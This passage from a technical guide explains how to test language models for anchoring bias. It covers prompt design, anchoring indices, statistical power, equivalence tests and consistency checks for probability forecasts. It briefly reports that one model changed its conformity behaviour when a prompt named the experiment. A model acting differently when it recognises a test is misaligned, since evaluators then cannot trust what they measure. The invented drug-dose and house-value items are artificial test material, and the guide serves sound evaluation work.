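To put the anchor in an earlier turn, the tester can have the user ask for a French translation of the sentence about the bell and then ask about the house in the same conversation. The file number should appear without a comma, as file numbers usually do. Leaving out the comma changes how the model divides the number into tokens, so if the file number has a weaker effect than the number in the bell sentence, the cause could be either its format or its meaning.

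The third set puts an irrelevant number beside a relevant one. The drug is invented, so the model cannot recall its dose.

> The guideline for brelvatine allows adults 4 to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight once a day. Severe symptoms favour a dose near the top of this range, and mild kidney disease favours one near the bottom. An adult patient has both. *(Added text goes here.)* What daily dose would you choose? End your answer with one line in the form "Dose: N mg", where N is a single whole number.

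| Version | Added text | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored baseline | The patient weighs 50 kg. | 200 to 300 mg |
| Room number, X = 205 or 295 | The patient is in room X and weighs 50 kg. | The same as the baseline for both values of X |
| Changed weight | The patient weighs 100 kg. | 400 to 600 mg, and twice the baseline |
| Changed weight with room number, X = 410 or 590 | The patient is in room X and weighs 100 kg. | The same as for 100 kg without a room number |
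| Reliable source, X = 205 or 295 | The patient weighs 50 kg. The ward pharmacist has reviewed the patient's records and recommends X mg. | A clearly higher dose when X is 295 |

If the guideline gave a single rate of 5 mg per kilogram, the question would be simple arithmetic and a capable model would probably answer 250 mg every time. The range and the two conflicting considerations require the model to use judgement, which an anchor could influence. Every room number is also a permissible dose for this patient, so if the room number moved the model's answer from 250 mg towards 295 mg, a check against the guideline would not catch the error.

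### Varying the position and wording

An anchor's effect can depend on where it appears in the prompt. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) moved an anchor through each position in an eight-sentence passage and tested 12 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era. The anchor shifted estimates less the later it appeared. In a companion experiment with 289 people, a number also had more influence when it came before the background information than after it. Newer models may behave differently, so a tester should try the number at the start of the prompt, in the middle and just before the question.

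The tester should also write each version in several wordings and use every wording with both the high and the low anchor. If the high anchor always came with "produced" and the low one with "generated", the verb could account for part of the difference. If the index varies greatly between wordings, the tester should report the range as well as the average.

The model's estimates have to be compared within each question, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that placing irrelevant text before benchmark questions barely changed models' overall accuracy but flipped individual answers. An anchor could also raise some of a model's estimates and lower others without changing their average.

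### Fixing the response format

Every version should ask for one number in a stated unit, on a line that a program can find. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a second model extracted the final estimate from each answer. For one question, it had not been told that the estimate should be in days, so it could not interpret a bare number. A separate instruction to convert the estimate to whole days fixed this. The second model also had to return "unknown" when an answer contained no single final figure. This is safer than taking the last number in the text, which in an anchoring test might be the anchor.

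Letting the model answer with any number is usually better than giving it a list of options, because a list in steps of 10% cannot show a shift from 31% to 34%. The tester should also decide whether the model may reason before it answers, and apply the same rule to every version of the question.

Each prompt needs a new conversation, with memory and web search switched off. Otherwise earlier anchors remain in the model's input, and the model could look up the answer instead of estimating it. If the anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, a model that saw both could also work out the exact answer by multiplying them and taking the square root (400 and 900 give 600). Sending the prompts in random order prevents a change in the provider's service from affecting only one version of a question.

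The rules for discarding answers can create an effect where there is none. Berthet removed individual anchoring scores below 0 or above 1, about an eighth of all observations. If anchors had no effect, random variation would scatter the scores on both sides of 0, and removing the negative ones would leave a positive average. A tester should keep such scores, discard only refusals and answers without a usable number, and report how many answers were discarded from each version.

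### Existing questions and templates

The largest source of questions is the Open Anchoring Quest, or OpAQ, a free collection of data from experiments on people. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes 88,914 estimates by 21,359 participants in 96 studies. Each row contains one estimate, the anchor, and details of the question and experiment, including whether the anchor was explicitly random, unexplained, relevant to the answer, or the participant's own (someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C). Other columns record whether there was a comparison question and whether participants could give any number or only one within a limited range.

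Of the 412 questions, 355 have a correct answer. A tester can select the ones that used explicitly random anchors, a comparison question and an open response, then compare a model's shift with that of people who saw the same anchors. Researchers chose these questions because people find them hard, but a model may well know the answers to some, such as the year the telephone was invented, so the tester still has to check the model's answers without an anchor. Keeping a question's form but replacing its subject with something more obscure often makes it hard enough. Questions written for language models are also available, such as the SynAnchors set from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025).

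Templates can produce more questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in the details from 200 management scenarios. Five tests per scenario gave them 1,000 tests of anchoring. In one, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control prompt contains only the question about the percentage. In the other prompt, that question follows one about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A separate program supplies the anchor, and the instructions for describing the task forbid any other numbers.

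The model under test answers the two prompts in separate calls, choosing from 11 options between 0% and 100%. It may reason freely first, and a follow-up prompt then extracts its choice. The options appear in reverse order in a random half of the tests, so that a preference for the first option doesn't look like anchoring. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could have affected the result.

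The templates produce varied questions well, but the anchoring pair needs changes before a tester can use it to identify an error. A manager who asks about spending more than 87% seems to be considering a figure that large, so the number isn't clearly irrelevant. Each pair also has only one anchor, so the effect of the number is mixed with the effect of the additional question. A tester could add a second version with a low anchor, state that both numbers are random, and replace the options with an open response. It would also help to ask for a quantity that can be checked later, such as the number of customers who will sign up, because there is no correct answer to how much a manager should spend.

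### How faults in a test show up

A famous question may test a model's recall of psychology research. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score. With the wheel-of-fortune question, signs of recall would be answers of 25% and 45%, the medians from 1974, or an effect that disappears when the tester changes the continent and the anchors.

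*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) dealt with this by keeping the original question as a positive control, a case in which the tester expects an effect, and excluding it from the overall results. The other questions use the same template but ask, for example, what share of UN members are in Asia or speak French. Some use the original anchors of 10 and 65, and others use new pairs that are also 55 points apart. A model might still recognise the pattern, because these questions closely resemble the original. Invented cases about roofs and houses resemble it less.

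One way to check whether a model saw a question in training is to show it the question in a separate conversation and ask where it comes from. *GenPT* (2026) did this with pictures from the Thematic Apperception Test, a psychological test in which people tell stories about ambiguous scenes. It asked about the test's name, the card's number and the scoring, and Gemini's answers about one picture were strong evidence that it knew the material. A model that can't identify a question may still have seen it in training, so a newly written question is safer than an old one the model doesn't recognize.

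When an anchor leaks information, the anchored answers tend to be more accurate than the baseline. A number that is always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth reveals the rough size of the answer, even if the prompt calls it random, so a model that knows nothing about the subject will improve its estimates by following it. Anchors based on the model's own unanchored answers avoid this, because they add no information about the truth beyond what the model already supplied. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines the kind of test in which the leak is most direct. The model looks for errors in a passage, and the number in the prompt is also the count that earns full marks, so the model can get a perfect score by copying the number without finding any errors.

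Anchors that are too extreme often split the answers into two groups, one near the anchor and one far from it. In Bose's experiment, 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor. A few such answers can dominate an average, so Bose reported the median index and gave the rate of outliers separately. If most answers are far from the anchor, the index may be close to 0 even though a more believable number would shift them. Repeating the test with less extreme anchors would reveal this.

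Recognising the test can also change a model's behaviour. Bose measured this by running each experiment twice, once with its name in the prompt and once as a routine task. In a test of conformity, gpt-oss-120b never adopted a unanimous group's wrong answer when the prompt described an ordinary task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring hardly changed. Naming the experiment raised the median index from 0.95 to 1.01 for invented quantities and left it at 0 for known facts. This suggests that explicit labels have little effect on anchoring, but the result comes from one model, and Bose did not test whether a model recognises an anchoring experiment without being told.

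A tester can look for mentions of "anchoring" or "a test" in the model's written reasoning, although their absence proves little. Making the prompts resemble ordinary work also helps, but it makes clearly irrelevant numbers harder to include. Few real requests mention a random-number generator, so a prompt that does is easier to recognise as a test, while a ticket number looks natural but might carry a little information. If a model's estimates shift with ticket numbers but not with numbers declared random, the difference may be due to the explicit warning or to recognition of the test, and the insurer's customers would still be exposed to the shifts caused by ticket numbers.

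## Measuring the size of the shift

The tester summarizes the answers to each version of a question in a number that measures how far the anchor moved the estimate, usually the anchoring index. The index needs adapting for some quantities, and the tester also has to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### The anchoring index

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model what a house is worth, after telling it that a random-number generator produced either 300,000 or 700,000. The median answer is 452,000 with the low anchor and 488,000 with the high one. The anchoring index is

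(488,000 − 452,000)/(700,000 − 300,000) = 36,000/400,000 = 0.09

so the estimate moved by 9% of the distance between the anchors.

The index can be negative, and the tester should keep the sign. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* took absolute values because some indices were negative, but doing so makes noise look like anchoring. If a model has an index of 0.2 on one question and −0.2 on another, the absolute values average 0.2 when the true average is 0. The paper counted a question as anchored only if the absolute index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant over 100 calls per anchor. That rule guards against noise, but it would count no questions as anchored for a model with an index of 0.3 on every question.

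For questions that followed an unrelated number, the same paper used the average percentage difference between answers with and without the number, again ignoring whether the answers rose or fell. If a model answered 400 or 600 at random, whatever the prompt, its answers with and without the number would differ by 21% on average. This exceeds the paper's 20% threshold, so only the accompanying significance test would stop the question from counting as anchored.

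A null test exposes such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In an anchoring test, the tester can randomly split the answers to one prompt in half, treat one half as if it came from the high-anchor prompt, and calculate the measure as usual. Over many questions, a sound measure averages about 0, but an unsigned one averages above 0.

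### Doses and probabilities

The plain index treats a rise from 5 to 20 mg as equal to a rise from 485 to 500 mg. For quantities that span orders of magnitude, ratios usually matter more than differences, so the tester can take logarithms first:

[ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)]/[ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For the house, the log index is ln(488/452)/ln(700/300) = 0.077/0.847, or 0.09 again. The plain and log indexes diverge when the anchors are far apart. If random numbers of 1 and 100 lead a model to recommend 5 mg and 20 mg of a drug, the plain index is 15/99, or 0.15, while the log index is ln 4/ln 100, or 0.30. The log index better reflects the danger, since the second dose is four times the first. Jhang calculates the log index separately for each question, which puts questions with different units on a common scale.

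Taking logarithms changes which shifts count as equal, so there is good reason to choose the scale before seeing the answers. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* objects that logarithms alter the data and distort the result, but using the raw numbers is also a choice of scale, and probably the worse one for doses.

Probabilities need a different transformation because they can't go below 0 or above 1. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and on this scale the first rise is 0.70 and the second 0.04. The index is the difference in log-odds between the two estimates, divided by the difference in log-odds between the two anchors. If anchors of 10% and 50% produce estimates of 20% and 30% for the warehouse roof, the index is 0.54/2.20, or about 0.25, nearly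 the same as the plain index. The two would differ more for rare events.

Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so in an experiment on base rates, Jhang treated anything below 0.5% as 0.5% and anything above 99.5% as 99.5%, and planned a second analysis with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. Such limits hide any shift beyond them, so a tester should report how many answers they affected.

### Comparing each anchor with the baseline

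To measure how far each anchor moved the estimate, the tester scores it against the unanchored baseline:

(anchored estimate − unanchored estimate)/(anchor − unanchored estimate)

If the model's unanchored estimate for the house is 470,000, the high anchor scores 18/230, or 0.08, and the low anchor scores −18/−170, or 0.11. If the unanchored estimate were 452,000 instead, the high anchor would score 0.15 and the low anchor 0. The anchoring index is 0.09 in both cases.

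This score becomes erratic when the anchor is close to the unanchored estimate, because the denominator is then nearly zero, and a few extreme scores can dominate an average. With an anchor of 475,000 and an unanchored estimate of 470,000, an answer of 480,000 scores 2 and an answer of 460,000 scores −2, though both answers are within about 2% of the unanchored estimate.

Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, avoided this by setting every anchor 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% above or below each participant's first estimate. The 236 students answered 24 questions, then answered them again after seeing the anchors. Anchors 60% above the first estimate raised the answers by about 31% on average, and anchors 80% above raised them by about 34%. Dividing each shift by the anchor's distance gives scores of 0.52 and 0.42. The score therefore depends on that distance, so a fair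 comparison between two models uses the same relative distances for both.

Teovanović also moved the 17.5% of scores that fell below 0 (no effect) or above 1 (a full shift) to the nearest limit. This biases the average upwards, as deleting the negative scores would. Copying a published formula can also cause errors. Berthet's formula, as printed, has the numerator reversed, so a full shift to the anchor would score −1. Working through one made-up example by hand is enough to catch this.

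Some researchers calculate anchoring scores using the correct answer in place of the unanchored estimate, which mixes the anchor's effect with errors that would occur without it. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, included one such score, (estimate − anchor)/(true value − anchor), where 1 means a correct answer and 0 means an answer equal to the anchor. Suppose the true value is 600 and a model answers 300 both with and without an anchor of 400. The score is −0.5, which could be mistaken for an extreme effect even though the anchor didn't change the answer.

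Weber and Röseler compared four scores for susceptibility to anchors in 78 people. Anchors shifted the estimates on 14 of 17 questions, but none of the scores reliably identified the more susceptible people. Reliability, which approaches 1 when a person's scores on different questions agree, was 0.15 at best. It reached 0.71 for Teovanović's scores, which used each person's own first estimate, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. Before ranking models by susceptibility, a tester should check that each half of the questions gives roughly the same ranking.

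### Source selectivity

Source selectivity is the index for informative numbers minus the index for irrelevant anchors of the same size. It measures how differently a model treats the two.

Suppose two models both value the house at 490,000 after seeing the random number 300,000 and at 510,000 after seeing 700,000, which gives each an index of 0.05. The tester then attributes the same two numbers to a surveyor whose report should get a weight w of 0.5. Model A answers 400,000 and 600,000, an index of 0.50. Model B answers 486,000 and 514,000, an index of 0.07, so it gives the surveyor's report much less weight than it should.

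| Model | Index, random numbers | Index, surveyor | Source selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Model C has the same selectivity as Model A, yet it moves halfway to a random number and almost all the way to a surveyor's figure. A tester should therefore report both indices along with the difference. A higher selectivity isn't always better, because a model that ignored random numbers and copied the surveyor's figure would score 1, twice the correct value here.

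### Reading the shift from log-probabilities

Repeated calls only approximate the probabilities behind a model's answers. When a model's log-probabilities are available, a tester can calculate the shift directly. Valencia-Clavijo did this in *Anchors in the Machine* with six open models, using the questions about UN members described earlier.

For each prompt, a program took 101 candidate answers, from "0%" to "100%", and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. It converted the totals to probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1. Multiplying each percentage by its probability and adding the results gives the model's expected answer. This calculation uses no random sampling and can detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer. In the earlier example, the model answers 20 at a temperature of 0 whatever the ticket number, but the calculation would show its expected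 answer rising from 23.75 to 25.

The expected answer was higher with the high anchor than with the low one in 58 of 60 cases, with ten prompts for each model. The two anchors were always 55 points apart. The largest shift came from Llama-2-7B, whose estimate of the EU's share of UN members rose from 31% with an anchor of 30 to 84% with an anchor of 85.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each candidate's log-probability. The prompt has four fields: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. The program built a prompt from every possible combination of fields and recorded the log-probability v of candidate answer i in each. The anchor's contribution is the average change from adding it to each of the eight combinations S of the other three fields:

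β(i) = (1/8) Σ [v(S with anchor) − v(S)]

This is a Banzhaf value, originally devised to measure the power of individual voters. The first version of the paper called it a Shapley value, which would weight the combinations by their size, but the revision corrects the name. Some of the combinations are incomplete prompts, such as a comparison question with no number in it, so the result partly depends on how a model responds to them.

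The paper then averages β over all 101 candidates and subtracts the low-anchor average from the high-anchor average. This difference is positive if the high anchor does more than the low anchor to make percentages in general likely, even if it doesn't favour high percentages over low ones. The sign of the difference is therefore weak evidence about anchoring.

The paper's composite score nevertheless adds this difference to the shift in the expected answer, weights each by its statistical significance, and adds or subtracts 0.15 depending on whether their directions agree. The table compares the composite scores with the average shifts in the paper's detailed results.

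| Model | Average shift, in points | Anchoring index | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 0.44 | 9.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 5.89 |

Phi-2 has the second-highest composite score even though it moved least, and GPT-Neo-125M has a negative score even though it moved towards the anchor on all ten prompts. On one of those prompts, GPT-Neo-125M's expected answer rose by 4.6 points. That rise adds at most 0.05 to the score, while the difference in β subtracts up to 0.30 and the disagreement between the two measures subtracts another 0.15. Valencia-Clavijo presents the composite as a descriptive index for this one experiment and accepts that a low rank does not imply a weaker shift. The plain anchoring index summarizes these data better.

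The significance tests in the paper are also hard to interpret. They treat the 101 candidate answers as separate observations, although all come from the same pair of prompts. They also check whether the average log-probability changed, but an anchor can make high answers more likely and low ones less likely without changing that average. Llama's 53-point shift on the EU question was not statistically significant, while a 1.5-point shift in Phi-2 was highly significant. The revised paper describes the tests as diagnostics that do not generalise to other prompts.

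Measuring from log-probabilities works best for short answers that a model gives immediately. It leaves out every answer outside the list of candidates, and it cannot show what a model would answer after reasoning in writing.

### Chance variation and the number of questions

An average index has two sources of chance variation. The model's answers vary from call to call, and the true index varies from question to question. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated answers to one prompt, as a fraction of the distance between the anchors, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true index across questions. With Q questions and n calls for each anchor, the standard error of the average index is about

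√[(τ² + 2σ²/n)/Q]

More calls per question reduce only the second term. Suppose τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.25. A test with 50 questions and 20 calls per anchor uses 2,000 calls and has a standard error of 0.030. Making five times as many calls on the same questions reduces it only to 0.029, but spreading the original 2,000 calls over 250 questions, with four per anchor, reduces it to 0.017. Once a tester has made enough calls to see how much the answers vary, new questions are usually a better use of further calls.

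The formula assumes that the question is the unit of analysis. Pairing up the calls and treating the 1,000 pairs in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 0.013, less than half the correct figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

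The bootstrap gives a correct interval without a formula. A program draws 50 questions at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the calls for each, and calculates the average index. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Different wordings of a question count as one question, because a model that anchors on one wording will probably anchor on the others. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that resamples this way.

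Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their separate averages. The tester subtracts one model's index from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √Q to get the standard error. Large shifts that both models show on the same question then largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-level comparisons, repeated calls, and token probabilities where available. It advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, since that changes the behaviour being measured.

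Testing many models or conditions also increases the chance of a false alarm. If none of 20 models anchored, testing each at the 5% level would still flag one on average. Holm's method, which both *evalci* and Jhang use, corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

### Showing that an anchor has no effect

A small test can easily miss a shift, so a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a model ignores anchors. To support a claim of "no anchoring", the tester first has to choose the smallest shift that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. If the insurer would charge the same premium for any two estimates less than 4 points apart, and the anchors are 40 points apart, the smallest effect of interest is an index of 4/40, or 0.10. Jhang preregistered the same value.

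An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out shifts that large in either direction. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an index of 0.10 or more and one against an index of −0.10 or less. If both reject at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the average shift is smaller than the limit. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

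| Design | Average index | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 20 calls per anchor | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| 50 questions, 20 calls per anchor | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | Too small to matter |
| 250 questions, 4 calls per anchor | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | Real, but too small to matter |

These intervals use the same values of τ and σ as before. An ordinary significance test would detect an effect only in the third row, although the first row's interval is the only one that includes shifts large enough to matter. If the true average index were 0, the design with 50 questions would pass the equivalence test about 90% of the time.

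Researchers have to choose the limit before seeing the data because the conclusion can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested whether ten pairs of language models had equivalent prediction errors. Five pairs passed with a limit of 0.02, and all ten passed with a limit of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 percentage points, chosen on practical grounds, and also reported results for 3 and 7 so that readers could apply a stricter or looser limit.

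A tester who set no limit in advance can still report the smallest limit that the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. They rule out larger effects but do not show that smaller ones are negligible. The same paper estimates the smallest effect that a test would detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors. For the 50-question design, that is an index of about 0.085.

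### What averages and rounding can hide

An equivalence test on the average index can miss shifts that cancel out. Suppose a model's index is 0.3 on half of the 50 questions and −0.3 on the other half. The 90% interval for the average would run from about −0.07 to 0.07, so the model would pass the test even though the anchors affected every answer. The standard deviation of the indices would reveal the shifts, because it would be about 0.31, whereas call-to-call variation alone would produce 0.08. A tester should plot the index for every question and report how many estimates moved towards the anchor, away from it, or not at all.

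Counting only movements in the expected direction can hide a change. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked a small Qwen model for five weighted estimates instead of one. The share of updates in the expected direction remained 65.8%, but fewer probabilities did not change and more moved in the wrong direction.

Rounding can exaggerate a shift as well as conceal it. On the 11-option scale that Malberg and colleagues used, a change from 34% to 36% could appear as a change from 30% to 40%. Models often round even when they can give any number. Suppose a model always values the house at 450,000 or 500,000, and gives the higher figure in 48% of calls with the low anchor and 52% with the high one. The median rises by 50,000, an index of 0.125, but the mean rises by only 2,000, an index of 0.005. If the shares were 10% and 45%, the median would not move, but the mean would rise by 17,500. When answers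 cluster on a few round numbers, the tester should report the mean and the share of each answer as well as the median.

Some prompts produce the same answer every time. On one of Lou and Sun's questions, the answers from three GPT models had a standard deviation of 0 when the prompt included a factual hint, while on another question the standard deviations ranged from 55 to 107. If a model always gives one answer with the low anchor and another with the high anchor, a t-test divides by zero, and if the answers vary only slightly, the result looks overwhelming. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports differences of more than 30 standard deviations because its three runs hardly varied, and it warns against reading them as ordinary effect sizes.

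Identical answers can also make the bootstrap misleading. If the index is 0 on all 50 questions, every resample gives 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, notes that such an interval describes the sample and does not give certainty about new cases. The model may have known all 50 answers. Checking the log-probabilities, where available, or using harder questions would show whether the anchors have any effect.

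A similar difficulty arises when only a few questions show any shift. *Fixed or Deleted?* uses a sign-flip test for its main comparisons. The test calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of the shifts would give an average at least as far from 0 as the one observed. If four questions shift and the rest do not, there are 16 ways to assign the signs, and two of them put all four shifts in the same direction. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, no matter how large the shifts are or how many times the tester repeats each call.

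## Checking consistency when no correct answer is known

A tester can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other even when there is no known correct answer to compare them with, as with a five-year forecast the model has just made or a valuation of a house that never goes on sale. Software engineers have used this approach since 1998, when T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to find. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes the idea as asking how the output should change, or stay the same, after a systematic change to the input.

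### Required relations between answers

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for x and for 180° − x, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either sine. For a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of swapping a word for a synonym, which shouldn't change the label. One relation can generate many tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations.

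Anchor invariance is a metamorphic relation, meaning a rule for how a model's answers to related prompts must compare. If two prompts differ only in an irrelevant anchor, the model's answers must follow the same distribution. The test compares answers within matched prompt sets, so it doesn't require knowing when the warehouse roof will fail. Informative numbers give a different relation, in which a higher figure from the surveyor must raise the estimate. When answers break a relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

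Valuations can also be checked against each other. If there is no bulk discount, ten identical vans are worth ten times as much as one. Suppose a model would normally value one van at 20,000 pounds and ten at 200,000, and that an irrelevant 100,000 in both prompts pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards it. The answers become 28,000 and 190,000, which are inconsistent because ten vans at 28,000 each would be worth 280,000.

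### Checks for probability forecasts

Probabilities must satisfy more relations than prices do. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten of these relations into tests. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, used GPT-4o to write logically related questions, and asked the forecaster each question separately. The table shows four of the checks, where A is the event that the owner replaces the warehouse roof within five years and B is the event that the owner sells the warehouse in that time.

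| Check | Required relation | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% and 80% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | P(A) = 30%, P(B) = 40%, P(A and B) = 35% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 30%, 50% and 25%, where the last should be 15% |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | P(B) = 40%, P(A given B) = 50%, P(A given not B) = 10%, but P(A) = 35% instead of 26% |

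Paleka and colleagues compare failures of different checks by measuring the arbitrage each allows, which is the profit a bettor could guarantee. In the negation example, each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 pound if the event happens. A bettor who sells both tickets at the model's prices collects 30p and 80p, pays out 1 pound whatever happens to the roof, and keeps 10p. If the prices added up to less than 1 pound, the bettor would buy both instead.

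The published measure uses a different kind of market, in which a bettor moves a probability from p to p′ and receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The best strategy here is to move 30% to 24.66% and 80% to 75.34%. If the owner replaces the roof, the bettor loses 0.1960 on the first question and gains 0.2095 on the second. If not, the bettor gains 0.0735 and loses 0.0600. The profit is 0.0135 either way. For a model that answers p for an event and q for its negation, the general formula is

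profit = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Two answers that should add up to 100% give about that profit if they are 50% and 60%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but give a profit of 0.057, because an error of the same size changes the odds much more near 0% or 100%.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti justifies using betting profit to measure inconsistency. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it, a set of probabilities fits some valid probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. A program that searches for the most profitable combination therefore tests every relation among the answers at once, including ones the tester hasn't thought of.

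However, the answers have to come from the same forecaster. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts in which different models each gave a probability for one of several mutually exclusive outcomes. Three models' probabilities for which party would win the 2026 election for governor of New York were 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. Each model could have been coherent by itself, but an agent that combined their answers would not be.

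### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes they already knew. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Across forecasters built from eight models of 2024, those with larger arbitrage violations tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Violations of the conditional check had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at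 both tasks.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of next-day stock movements and calculated the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make from inconsistencies in each model's answers. This profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

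Inconsistency can also indicate which of a single model's answers to distrust. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models short records, such as a fault-inspection log, from which the exact probability could be calculated. Potash asked each model for the probability directly, then for the parts needed to compute it by the law of total probability. Within every model, questions with a larger gap between the two results tended to have larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because two different figures for one probability cannot both be right. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

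Some of these gaps are sampling noise. Potash asked a subset of questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but Gemini's tended to persist when the wording changed. GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several of its answers would remove much of the problem.

Simple checks have become less useful for telling models apart, at least when the prompt contains all the evidence. Nearly all of Potash's models passed the sum-to-1 checks, and most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two basic consistency scores. Forecasters that search the web still fail such checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports an average squared negation error of 0.047 for a GPT-5.1 forecaster, which means that its probabilities for an event and its negation typically add up to about 22 points more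 or less than 100%. Separate searches for the event and its negation may return different evidence.

Making forecasts consistent does little by itself to make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove the arbitrage, it became more consistent on the checks they had used but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a model reconcile them without training it to do so made the score 4.0% worse. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts improved the score by 9.3% using the reasoning behind each forecast but by only 2.7% without it, so the gain came largely from weighing the evidence again.

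Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained on the outcomes of past events, its arbitrage violations on the checks by Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall, but its violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

### Putting the same stray number in both questions

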